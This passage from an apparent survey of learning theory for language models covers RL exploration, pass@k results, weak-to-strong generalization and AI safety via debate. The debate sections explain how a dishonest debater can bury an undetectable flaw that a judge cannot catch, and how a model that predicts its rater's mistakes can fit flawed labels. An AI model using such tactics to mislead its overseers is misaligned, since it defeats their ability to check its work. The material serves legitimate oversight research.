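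A simplified version of their construction shows where the extra difficulty comes from. Each observation contains a string of random bits and the parity of a secret subset of them. The environment flips the parity bit if the hidden state is 1, then flips the result with probability 1/2 − δ. Someone who is told the state can undo the first flip, which leaves an ordinary noisy parity. An explorer, who never learns the state, can add two successive observations to cancel it, but this combines their errors. With δ = 0.01, the share of wrong labels rises from 49% to 49.98%, and detecting a signal by averaging takes 2,500 times as many labels.

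This separation concerns exploration without rewards. For learning with rewards, Golowich and colleagues show that free access to an accurate predictor doesn't always make the problem easy, because the learner may be unable to find anything useful to predict. Their proof assumes that a strong kind of pseudorandom function exists.

Prediction is all a learner needs for tasks with only one step, and for some tasks where each action has a deterministic effect. Writing text is deterministic in this sense, since each token is added to the end, but the method for deterministic tasks also needs the number of hidden states to be small. Prediction is also enough if recorded attempts already cover all the relevant states. A base model with good coverage helps a language model in a similar way, since it supplies the varied attempts that the learner would otherwise have to find by exploring.

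### New abilities or more frequent successes?

Training with automatic checks often raises language models' scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more often. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and the second 0.05% of the time. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5.5% to 30%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from 96% to 56%, because it now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

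Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that standard training often raises pass@1 but does not raise pass@k when k is large, and sometimes lowers it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar result in five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. On three sets of mathematics problems, standard training lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They also cite studies in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve, so the limit may come from common training recipes rather than from learning from rewards itself.

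Reinforcement learning can shrink the range of problems a model solves, even though a problem it never solves produces no updates and so its behavior on that problem should stay the same. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) counted the training questions that a model had solved at least once during training, and compared the count with what the base model solved in the same number of samples. Reinforcement learning was ahead at first but ended up behind. The trained model also produced fewer different answers to the questions it hadn't solved. As it settled on fixed answers to the questions it could solve, it apparently became less varied on the others too.

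Song and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a bonus of 1/√N for an answer the model had already given N times to the same question. Counting answers is practical because the base models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even across many samples. The bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve their test scores, perhaps because it encouraged them to revisit wrong answers. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for answers given fewer than four times and negative for answers given more than four times. This version beat standard training at nearly every k from 1 to 32.

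Most of the gain from training can also come from changing a small share of tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a trained version on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They generated text with the base model and, wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, used the trained model's choice. This replaced about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 in a typical response, and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

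| How the response was written | Solved at the first attempt |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token where the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's top token where they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The base model wrote 96% of the text in the fourth row, so it could evidently do most of the reasoning with the right guidance. This favours the view that training mainly selects among things a model can already do. That selection isn't trivial, though, since inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later tokens.

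Making the base model's likely responses even more likely did not do so either. Zhang and colleagues tried a method that aims to draw each response with a probability proportional to the fourth power of its original probability. It raised the MATH-500 scores of three base models by two to four points but gave no consistent gain on AIME. The AIME result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, which suggests that the method itself works poorly on long texts.

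At 16 attempts, the trained model still solved more problems than the base model, 40% compared with 30%. At 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% and the trained model 61.4%. Training had therefore reduced variety more than its gain in accuracy required. The mixture takes more compute than the trained model alone, because both models have to run for every token.

Pass@256 is an imperfect measure of ability because it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. Counting lucky guesses favours models that give varied answers. The cut-off of 256 attempts is also arbitrary. A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of counting as solved, so training that raised its pass rate to one in ten would look as if it had created a new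 ability.

Learning from rewards depends on whether the base model produces good responses often enough for them to appear in the samples a developer can feasibly draw. The base model could already have written everything the trained model writes, but only in the trivial sense that a language model gives some probability to almost any text.

### Raising the pass rate first

Small improvements at each step of a task can greatly reduce the exploration needed. Suppose a task requires 40 choices and succeeds only if all of them are right.

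| Chance of each right choice | Attempts per success, on average |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.1 trillion |
| 70% | 1.6 million |
| 80% | 7,500 |
| 90% | 68 |

Developers can raise these chances by training the model on demonstrations or by mid-training, an extra stage of next-token training on selected material between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The demonstrations only have to make success common enough for the model to learn from rewards, even if it is still unreliable.

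*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies this sequence of training stages on a mixture of parity examples. An invented mixture shows how the stages can complement each other. Suppose that 1% of the training texts work out a long parity step by step, and the rest give only the answer. A model that imitates these texts learns the steps but writes them only 1% of the time. Otherwise it guesses, so its answers are right 50.5% of the time overall.

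If the model now repeatedly imitates its own successful attempts, each round doubles the odds that it works out the answer rather than guessing, because worked answers always succeed and guesses succeed half the time. After ten rounds, it works out the answer 91% of the time and is right 96% of the time. But if only one text in a trillion had shown the steps, the model would almost never have produced a worked answer for the rewards to reinforce.

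A curriculum, which orders the training problems by difficulty, can do the same without demonstrations. A model that makes each choice correctly 50% of the time succeeds on a five-choice task once in 32 attempts. If practice on such tasks raises its accuracy per choice to 80%, it succeeds on ten-choice tasks 11% of the time. If practice on those raises its accuracy to 90%, it succeeds on the 40-choice task about once in 68 attempts. This works only if the skill carries over from short tasks to long ones.

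A reverse curriculum starts the model near the end of a demonstrated solution. With one choice left, half of its attempts succeed. Once the model has learned that choice, the developer moves the starting point back by one. If 16 attempts are enough at each starting point, all 40 take 640 attempts. The demonstration already solves that problem, so the training is useful only if the model learns something it can use on other problems.

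Cai and colleagues combined a curriculum with a few demonstrations. They measured how many attempts the model needed to solve each problem by sampling up to 256 attempts, three times over. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that took the model more than 32 attempts and ten that it couldn't solve in 256. A stronger model wrote solutions to these 20 problems, and the model being trained learned from them before reinforcement learning on a wider set. That set became harder as the model improved, but always included enough solvable problems to provide a signal.

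This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas standard training had barely changed it. The result is good evidence that a few well-chosen solutions can extend what a model can solve. But the new methods could have come from the teacher, so it isn't evidence that rewards alone can do this.

Multi-turn exploration also reduces computation, by letting the learner return to a partial response and try different continuations. If the base model makes each of the 40 choices correctly half the time and the best policy always does, C_cov is about a trillion, but the ratio of the best policy's probability to the base model's is at most 2 for any single choice. Foster and colleagues give a version of SpannerSampling whose computation depends on this per-choice ratio. It works backwards from the last step, estimating the value of continuations from a varied collection of partial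 responses. A step can be as long as a lemma in a proof, and the learner still receives rewards only for complete responses.

The guarantee requires the best policy to be a linear softmax at every step. This is a strong assumption, as a yes/no lock with 40 two-way switches shows. The largest ratio for each switch is again 2, but opening the lock can take a trillion tries because it gives no feedback on partly correct settings. No short list of features chosen in advance can therefore satisfy the assumption for every combination.

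## How can a student learn more than its weak teacher knows?

A capable starting model can also make up for labels that are often wrong. In experiments, a larger model trained on a smaller model's labels often makes fewer mistakes than the smaller model, even though those labels contain all of the smaller model's mistakes. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, and they study it partly because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

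### The 2023 experiments

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They relied on fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on one task. Each experiment had three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
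3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the student does no better than the teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. In an image recognition test, the teacher classified 56.6% of images correctly, the student 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 41.5%. A smaller student classified only 60.7% correctly, but its PGR was higher, at 57.8%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%. PGR therefore can't be used to rank students with different ceilings.

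The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 sets of yes/no language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | A term in training that favours confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
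| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies, without the preferences |

The confidence term strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In follow-up experiments by the research group EleutherAI, only a version of this term showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

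The last row of the table is the most worrying, because RLHF depends on a model that predicts people's preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably work poorly for models more capable than their supervisors. They couldn't explain why predicting preferences was so much harder than the language tasks.

### Why imperfect copying can help

Suppose a teacher marks two versions of the same answer, which differ only in wording. Both deserve a 6, but the wording affects the teacher's marks, which are 9 and 5. The student's representation, the internal description of an input from which it computes its output, is the same for both versions. The student therefore has to give them the same mark, and the one that best fits the teacher's marks is 7. The teacher's mean squared error is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5, and the student's is 1.

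The student's hypothesis class contains only rules that ignore the wording, so the student cannot reproduce the part of the teacher's error that depends on wording. The teacher's marks are also one too high on average, and the student inherits this error because its rules can express it. A student with a richer representation, which could tell the two versions apart, would copy the 9 and the 5 and be no more accurate than the teacher.

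Burns and colleagues tested this explanation on science questions. The student was a linear classifier that used all the features a pretrained model computed for each question, and the teachers were classifiers that used only some of them. The student could therefore reproduce any teacher exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels that they had flipped at random, matching the teachers' error rates, it became far more accurate than its labels.

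When random flips were added to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features, the student recovered roughly the accuracy the teacher had before the flips. The student had averaged away the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

A real student that can express its teacher's errors can still surpass the teacher if it learns the errors more slowly than the task. When Burns and colleagues trained students much larger than their teachers to predict preferences, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that moment takes correct labels. More feedback from the same teacher can therefore make a student worse, and with unlimited labels and enough training, Burns and colleagues would expect the student to imitate its teacher perfectly, which gives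 a PGR of zero.

In these experiments, larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. This suggests that the mistakes of a much smaller model are hard for a pretrained model to fit.

### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this mechanism into a theorem about squared errors. The misfit is the mean squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the teacher's labels. They prove that

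student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

In the marking example, the student's 7 differs from each label by 2, so the misfit is 4 and the bound is 5 − 4 = 1, which equals the student's error.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. It treats each rule as a point, and the mean squared difference between two rules as the squared distance between them. The student is the point in its class closest to the teacher, and the correct rule is another point in that class. The angle at the student, between the directions to the teacher and to the correct rule, must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could move slightly towards the correct rule and get closer to the teacher. The squared distance from the teacher to the correct rule is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

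This argument needs three assumptions. The student's class must contain the correct rule. The class must also be convex, meaning that the average of any two rules in it is also in it, as is the case when training changes only a final linear layer. Finally, the student must find the best fit over all possible inputs, not just over a sample. Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version of the result for finite samples and for classes that only come close to the correct rule. The sampling error in this version shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving that error takes 16 times as many examples.

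These extra errors mattered in an experiment where models predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat. For the best of eight teachers, the teacher's error minus the misfit was 0.897, but the student's actual error was 1.071. Teacher error minus misfit still identified the best of the eight students and ranked the rest correctly except for three swaps between neighbours. However, calculating it requires correct labels to measure the teacher's error, and anyone who has those labels could test the students directly.

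A student gains by disagreeing with its teacher only if the student's representation suits the task. If the wording did matter and the right marks were 9 and 5, the student would still answer 7 and the misfit would still be 4, but it would now measure how much worse the student is than its teacher. Charikar and colleagues saw this when they swapped the roles of the two models. It also happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. An eight-layer network then learned a worse representation than a two-layer one. In this theory, a student is "strong" because of the quality of its representation, and a bigger network doesn't always have a better one.

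Most of the 2023 experiments involved classification, where models output probabilities and squared error isn't the usual measure. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But this divergence isn't symmetric, and the theorem requires training to minimise it in the opposite direction from usual.

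Suppose an answer is right with probability 80%, and the teacher assigns it a probability of 90% for one wording and 50% for the other. A student that can't distinguish the wordings has to assign both the same probability.

| | Training in the theorem's direction | Ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student's probability | 75% | 70% |
| Teacher's error | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Misfit, in the direction that training minimises | 0.112 | 0.102 |
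| Teacher's error minus misfit | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Student's error | 0.007 | 0.026 |

Both students beat the teacher, but the guarantee doesn't hold for ordinary training. Standard classifiers also don't form a convex class, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a weighted average of k classifiers and prove that the extra error this introduces shrinks to zero as k grows. In their experiments, the misfit described the gain well when k was around 100. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a related bound that averages over both the data and the models that training might produce.

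All these guarantees for classification concern the quality of the probabilities. A student can improve on this measure without getting more answers right.

### How far a student can move from its teacher

A student can't beat its teacher without disagreeing with it, but training on the teacher's labels is designed to remove disagreement. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make this tension precise. If D is the average divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, they prove that the student's error lies between

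teacher's error − C√D and teacher's error + C√D,

where C is a constant. The upper limit protects against a student that goes badly wrong, and the lower limit restricts how much it can improve. Unlike the misfit theorem, the result doesn't say in which direction the student will move.

They prove a similar result for calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 70%. For yes/no questions, the teacher's and student's calibration errors, by the usual measure, differ by at most √(1 − e^(−D)). If D is 0.01 and the teacher's calibration error is 0.15, the student's is between 0.05 and 0.25. If D falls to 0.0001, the range narrows to between 0.14 and 0.16. A student that closely imitates an overconfident teacher is therefore overconfident too.

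Yao and colleagues tested small language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on judging which of two replies is more harmless, using about 4,000 examples for each stage. More capable teachers produced more accurate students, but the students' calibration error first fell and then rose as teacher capability increased. Larger students also tended to be worse calibrated. A teacher chosen only for accuracy can therefore produce a student whose confidence is unreliable.

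### Why the most accurate teacher may not be the best

A more accurate teacher can even produce a less accurate student. Suppose another teacher gives both versions of the answer an 8. Its mean squared error is 4, which is lower than that of the teacher who gave a 9 and a 5. But its error doesn't depend on the wording, so the student copies all of it and also has a mean squared error of 4. A student trained by the less accurate teacher has an error of only 1.

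Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the general theory for linear students. If training finds the rule closest to the teacher's that the student can express, the student's error is the sum of the part of the correct rule that it can't express and the part of the teacher's error that it can. In their example, the teachers' mean squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Only the direction of the teachers' errors relative to the student's representation differs between the two.

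In a simulation with many teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking teachers by accuracy and by value gave the same order. Accuracy can also be a poor guide to combining teachers. The weights that give the most accurate combined labels can be far from those that give the best student, because the most accurate combination may nearly exclude a teacher whose large errors the student would have filtered out.

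By the two-worlds argument, unlabelled data can't determine which teacher to use. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, the same labels from each teacher and the same trained students, which differ only in the correct rule. A student trained on one teacher's labels has an error 1 higher than that teacher's in one situation and 3 lower in the other.

A modest number of correct labels can be enough to weight the teachers well. With m teachers and n correct labels, the expected loss from imperfect weights is roughly the variance of the label noise times (m − 1)/n. For nine teachers and 800 labels, that is about one-hundredth of the noise variance, however complicated the student's representation is.

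All of this evidence is mathematical or simulated, and Li and Cai leave open how often a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide in practice. They cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found, in real models, that gains also depend on how well teacher and student complement each other. Yao and colleagues did find that better teachers produced better students, but the teachers in each family shared a design and differed mainly in size, so their errors probably had a similar structure. Accuracy may be a better guide for choosing within a family than for choosing between a small model, a set of hand-written rules and a panel of human experts.

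### When the student is biased too

The misfit theorem guarantees that the student improves on its teacher, but not that it reaches the truth. In the marking example, the student's answer stays at 7 no matter how many labels the teacher supplies. Somerstep and colleagues explain why common remedies don't correct this kind of error.

One analysis treats a language model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as personas. The strong model answers well but adopts the desired persona too rarely, while the weak teacher adopts it reliably but answers badly. The ideal student would combine the strong model's answers with the teacher's choice of persona.

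Training the strong model directly on the teacher's answers moves it towards the right persona but also towards the teacher's bad answers. Mixing in the strong model's original data doesn't solve this, because those data favour the wrong persona, and training on a mix of two biased sources generally gives a biased model.

Label refinement is meant to avoid the bad answers. The strong model reads some of the teacher's examples, infers what kind of response is wanted, and writes new answers to train on. If it assigns 90% probability to the right persona after reading the examples, about 10% of the new answers still come from the wrong one. Collecting more answers the same way doesn't change that share.

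The method that converges estimates the concepts in each source separately, matches them, and takes the answers from the strong model and the proportions from the teacher. Somerstep and colleagues tried a simplified version with GPT-4o-mini as the student and four smaller models as teachers. They sorted the student's answers into clusters and trained it on the cluster closest to the teacher's answers. Direct training made the student less accurate, and refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. The clustering method did well on both accuracy and persona. This was a favourable test, because the persona is visible in the style of a reply, whereas nobody knows how to separate sound from unsound reasoning by clustering.

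On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, training GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on weaker models' solutions did not teach it any mathematical reasoning. Training on refined solutions worked better, but not as well as training on solutions from a more capable model. Comparing a student only with its teacher can be misleading, because a strong model that beats its teacher may still have performed better before it was trained on the teacher's labels.

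### Where the missing information comes from

A teacher's labels don't indicate which of them are wrong, so a student that corrects the mistakes must use other knowledge, which it gained in pretraining. The labels help the student identify the task, and much of its skill at the task comes from this prior knowledge.

Two other findings from Burns and colleagues support this view. On several of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with just five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels, so they evidently had most of the knowledge already. Fine-tuning on weak labels also made that knowledge easier to extract. A linear classifier trained with correct labels on a model's internal features averaged 72% accuracy before the model was fine-tuned on weak labels and 78% afterwards, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct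 labels.

Pretraining can help a student surpass its teacher only if it provided the relevant knowledge. Burns and colleagues warn that their models' pretraining data probably included human discussions of many of the test tasks, which made the knowledge unusually easy to draw out. No such text would exist for a task that people can't do. The image experiment is partly reassuring, because its students were pretrained without labelled images and still recovered about half the gap. But their pretraining did include many images, and an abstract skill may be harder to learn in this way.

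It also fails if the student can model the teacher's errors as easily as the task. To test an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's verdict to every question, so the student could match the labels by repeating it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

Future models may be much closer to this extreme than the students of 2023. Those students had no training in predicting a smaller model's answers, but language models learn from a great deal of human writing, including human misconceptions. A model that can predict how a human rater will judge an answer, mistakes included, can fit the rater's labels perfectly without using what it knows about the right answer. If it does, its misfit and its gain are both zero.

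## Can a judge check work it could not have produced?

A judge who can't solve a problem may still be able to recognise a correct solution. For example, 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. Someone who tries every prime in turn needs 169 divisions to find the smaller one, but anyone shown 1,009 × 1,013 can check it with a single multiplication. Doubling the number of digits makes the multiplication about four times as long but roughly squares the number of trial divisions. Faster factoring methods exist, but nobody knows one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

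A certificate is a short piece of evidence that makes a claim easy to check. Two factors of a number, for example, are a certificate that the number isn't prime. "This program has a bug" also has a certificate, an input on which the program fails. "This program has no bug" often has no known certificate, because the claim is about every possible input. Many of the claims people most want to check have this form, such as the claim that a treatment is the best available or that a plan has no dangerous side effects. Theorists believe, but haven't proved, that some claims of this kind have no short certificate.

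### Debate

An opponent can help a judge with such claims by looking for the exception. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training two AI models to compete in a zero-sum debate in front of a human judge. Both models see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal relies on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

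A debate follows only one line of argument. If every statement has ten possible replies and the argument is ten statements deep, there are ten billion possible lines, but the judge reads only ten statements. The judge can rely on that one line if both sides choose their best statement at every turn. Similarly, a novice can tell who won a game of Go without understanding the moves.

Suppose, for example, that one model, Alice, claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She must state how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. If she claims four below 8 and three from 8 upwards, her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half, which contains only 11 and 13. Alice then splits her count for that half in the same way, and Bob again points to a half where her count is wrong. After four halvings, Alice is making a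 false claim about a single number, such as that 15 is prime, and the judge can check that. If the range instead covers all numbers of up to 100 bits, it contains about 10^30 candidates, but 100 halvings are enough to reach a single number.

Irving and colleagues describe what a judge with polynomial time can decide as the number of statements grows.

| What the judge hears | Questions that perfect play settles | Example |
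| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | P: the judge can work out the answer | Is 1,009 × 1,013 equal to 1,022,117? |
| One statement | NP: a "yes" has a short certificate | Does this number have a factor below a billion? |
| A statement and a reply | Σ₂P: some proposal survives every objection | Can a circuit of 50 gates do the same job as this one? |
| Many alternating statements | PSPACE: a computer with a polynomial amount of memory can find the answer, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns? |

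The theorem for the last row assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of the range contains Alice's error, and for 100-bit numbers the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 10^15 steps. They present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debaters who chose which pixels to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

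### What an honest debater has to compute

If an honest debater needs far more computing than a dishonest one, training could reward lies. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols that avoid this. In the simplest, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and a human judges only that step. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Humans answer a constant number of questions, however long the argument is.

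The competition between the debaters is essential. In the best-known theorems about interactive proofs, a single untrusted prover can convince a limited judge of any true statement in PSPACE. But those theorems require a precise mathematical definition of a correct step, so they do not apply when the only standard is human judgement that nobody can write as a formula.

The protocol requires an argument that careful people could check in full, given enough time. It therefore saves human effort but doesn't extend what humans could verify in principle. The prime count doesn't meet this requirement because its complete justification covers 10^30 numbers.

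In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the question is what a circuit with about a million gates outputs. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate was named, then three more for the gate's value and its two inputs. For any question that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and a bit in a formal transcript is much easier to judge than a paragraph of legal reasoning.

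People also disagree about individual steps. In an example from the 2023 paper, Alice reviews the research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She has to estimate the share of human raters who would agree that the flaw is there, such as three-quarters. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close to her estimate.

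The number of human judgements then grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is. If every share shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of reaching the conclusion shifts by less than K points. "Constant" doesn't mean small here. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because they require measuring the share of raters to within a fraction of a percentage point. (A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.)

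### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out the complete argument takes a lot of work, so other versions of debate let Alice split a claim into parts and expand only the part that Bob disputes. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this after testing debates between people. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

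Factoring is an example. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are given a number N that is the product of two large random primes. The fast Miller–Rabin test shows them both that N isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice claims that N is prime, splits the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor N to find out which. If he guesses, Alice splits his chosen range into ten again. If only one of the ten claims is false at each level, Bob's chance of following the error through six levels is one in a million.

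The failure is computational. N determines its factors, just as a published hash determines a password, so a debater with unlimited computing power would find them and refute Alice at once. The judge cannot tell Alice's argument from a sound one, because nobody can point to a mistake in either. Here the judge could run the fast test instead, but other claims may have no easy alternative.

### Debating with probabilities

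Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims, and Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and states whether his probability is too high or too low.
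4. They repeat the last two steps with that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

At each level, Alice is rewarded if Bob's new probabilities differ from his previous estimate in the direction she named, and penalized if they differ in the opposite direction. At the last level, the human's judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then gives every subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is wrong about it by only ten percentage points and Alice earns little, so her inability to find the flaw now counts against her.

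Bob could give the same answer to an honest argument in which all ten subclaims are true and necessary. He would again be off by only ten points on each subclaim, but together these errors would lead him to reject a true conclusion. To rule this out, the theorem requires the argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of changing.

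An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. Arguments from many independent pieces of evidence have a lower ρ. Suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. The claim fails only if at least ten of the positive results are wrong. If exactly ten are wrong, chosen at random from the 40, each positive study has a one in four chance of being wrong while the claim always fails, so ρ is 4. It would also be 4 with 6,000 studies in the same proportions.

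If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can guarantee a minimum average reward. If she lies, Bob can keep her average reward below that level, whether or not the argument is stable. Unstable arguments therefore lose even when they are true. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but this rule could exclude a lot of mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handing mathematical subclaims to software that checks formal proofs. The first version of their theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrects the definition.

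With ten subclaims per level, six levels and ρ = 4, the training signal occurs in about one debate in 4,000, compared with one in a million if Bob guesses. But the guarantee may require a lot of computing. The bound on Bob's computing includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level, and it grows at least as fast as ρ^(2d), where d is the number of levels. Writing out the full argument takes about q^d parts. For ρ = 4, the bound can be lower than q^d only if q is above 16, and 2^(3q) is then more than 2 × 10^15. These are upper limits, and a trained model might need far less.

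The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Each correction requires knowing the truth, which can take an exponential amount of computation. Training would have to find such a Bob some other way, and nobody has proved that it will. The analysis covers average rewards, not the outcome of each debate, and it doesn't address human judges' systematic errors.

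### Verifying a learned model

The work to be checked may be a rule learned from data. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) studies a verifier who has some labelled data and receives such a rule from an untrusted prover.

Checking a proposed rule is easy if the class contains a perfect rule. The verifier can test the proposed rule on fresh examples, and a rule that errs on more than 5% of cases gets all 90 random examples right less than 1% of the time. By comparison, the earlier bound for learning one of 2^1000 rules to the same accuracy was 27,900 examples. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) likewise notes that the number of examples needed for this check doesn't depend on the length of the inputs.

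Checking is harder when no rule in the class is perfect. A verifier can quickly find that a proposed rule errs on 25% of cases, but that doesn't show whether another rule would err on only 20%. Again, there is no obvious certificate that the proposed rule is the best in the class.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a prover can sometimes help a verifier. For one class of rules, verification takes significantly fewer samples than learning. They also give a multi-round protocol for functions made up of a small number of parities. The prover chooses inputs and asks for their labels, while the verifier needs only random examples. This helps a lot because nobody knows a fast way to find even one parity from noisy random examples. But for another class they describe, verification takes about as many samples as learning.

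Later work, including *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), gives more cases where verifying takes fewer resources than learning. *Refereed Learning* (2025) points out that much of the research on powerful but untrusted helpers is about checking whether someone ran a particular learning algorithm correctly, which doesn't help with an opaque model whose training is unknown. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can also have defects that no efficient examination would find.

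Verifying one rule is a much smaller task than agreeing about everything. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI. They exchange messages until their expectations about M tasks differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing, the upper bound on the time they need to agree grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the world. Forty independent yes/no facts give about a trillion states. A lower bound shows that some of the extra work from adding tasks and agents is unavoidable, and limited computing and noisy messages can make the process exponentially slower.

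The requirement takes many resources to meet because it is so broad. The result doesn't contradict the theorems about debate, where the judge needs a correct verdict on only one question at a time. The result is a good reason to seek agreement on a short list of priorities first.

### Do real judges benefit?

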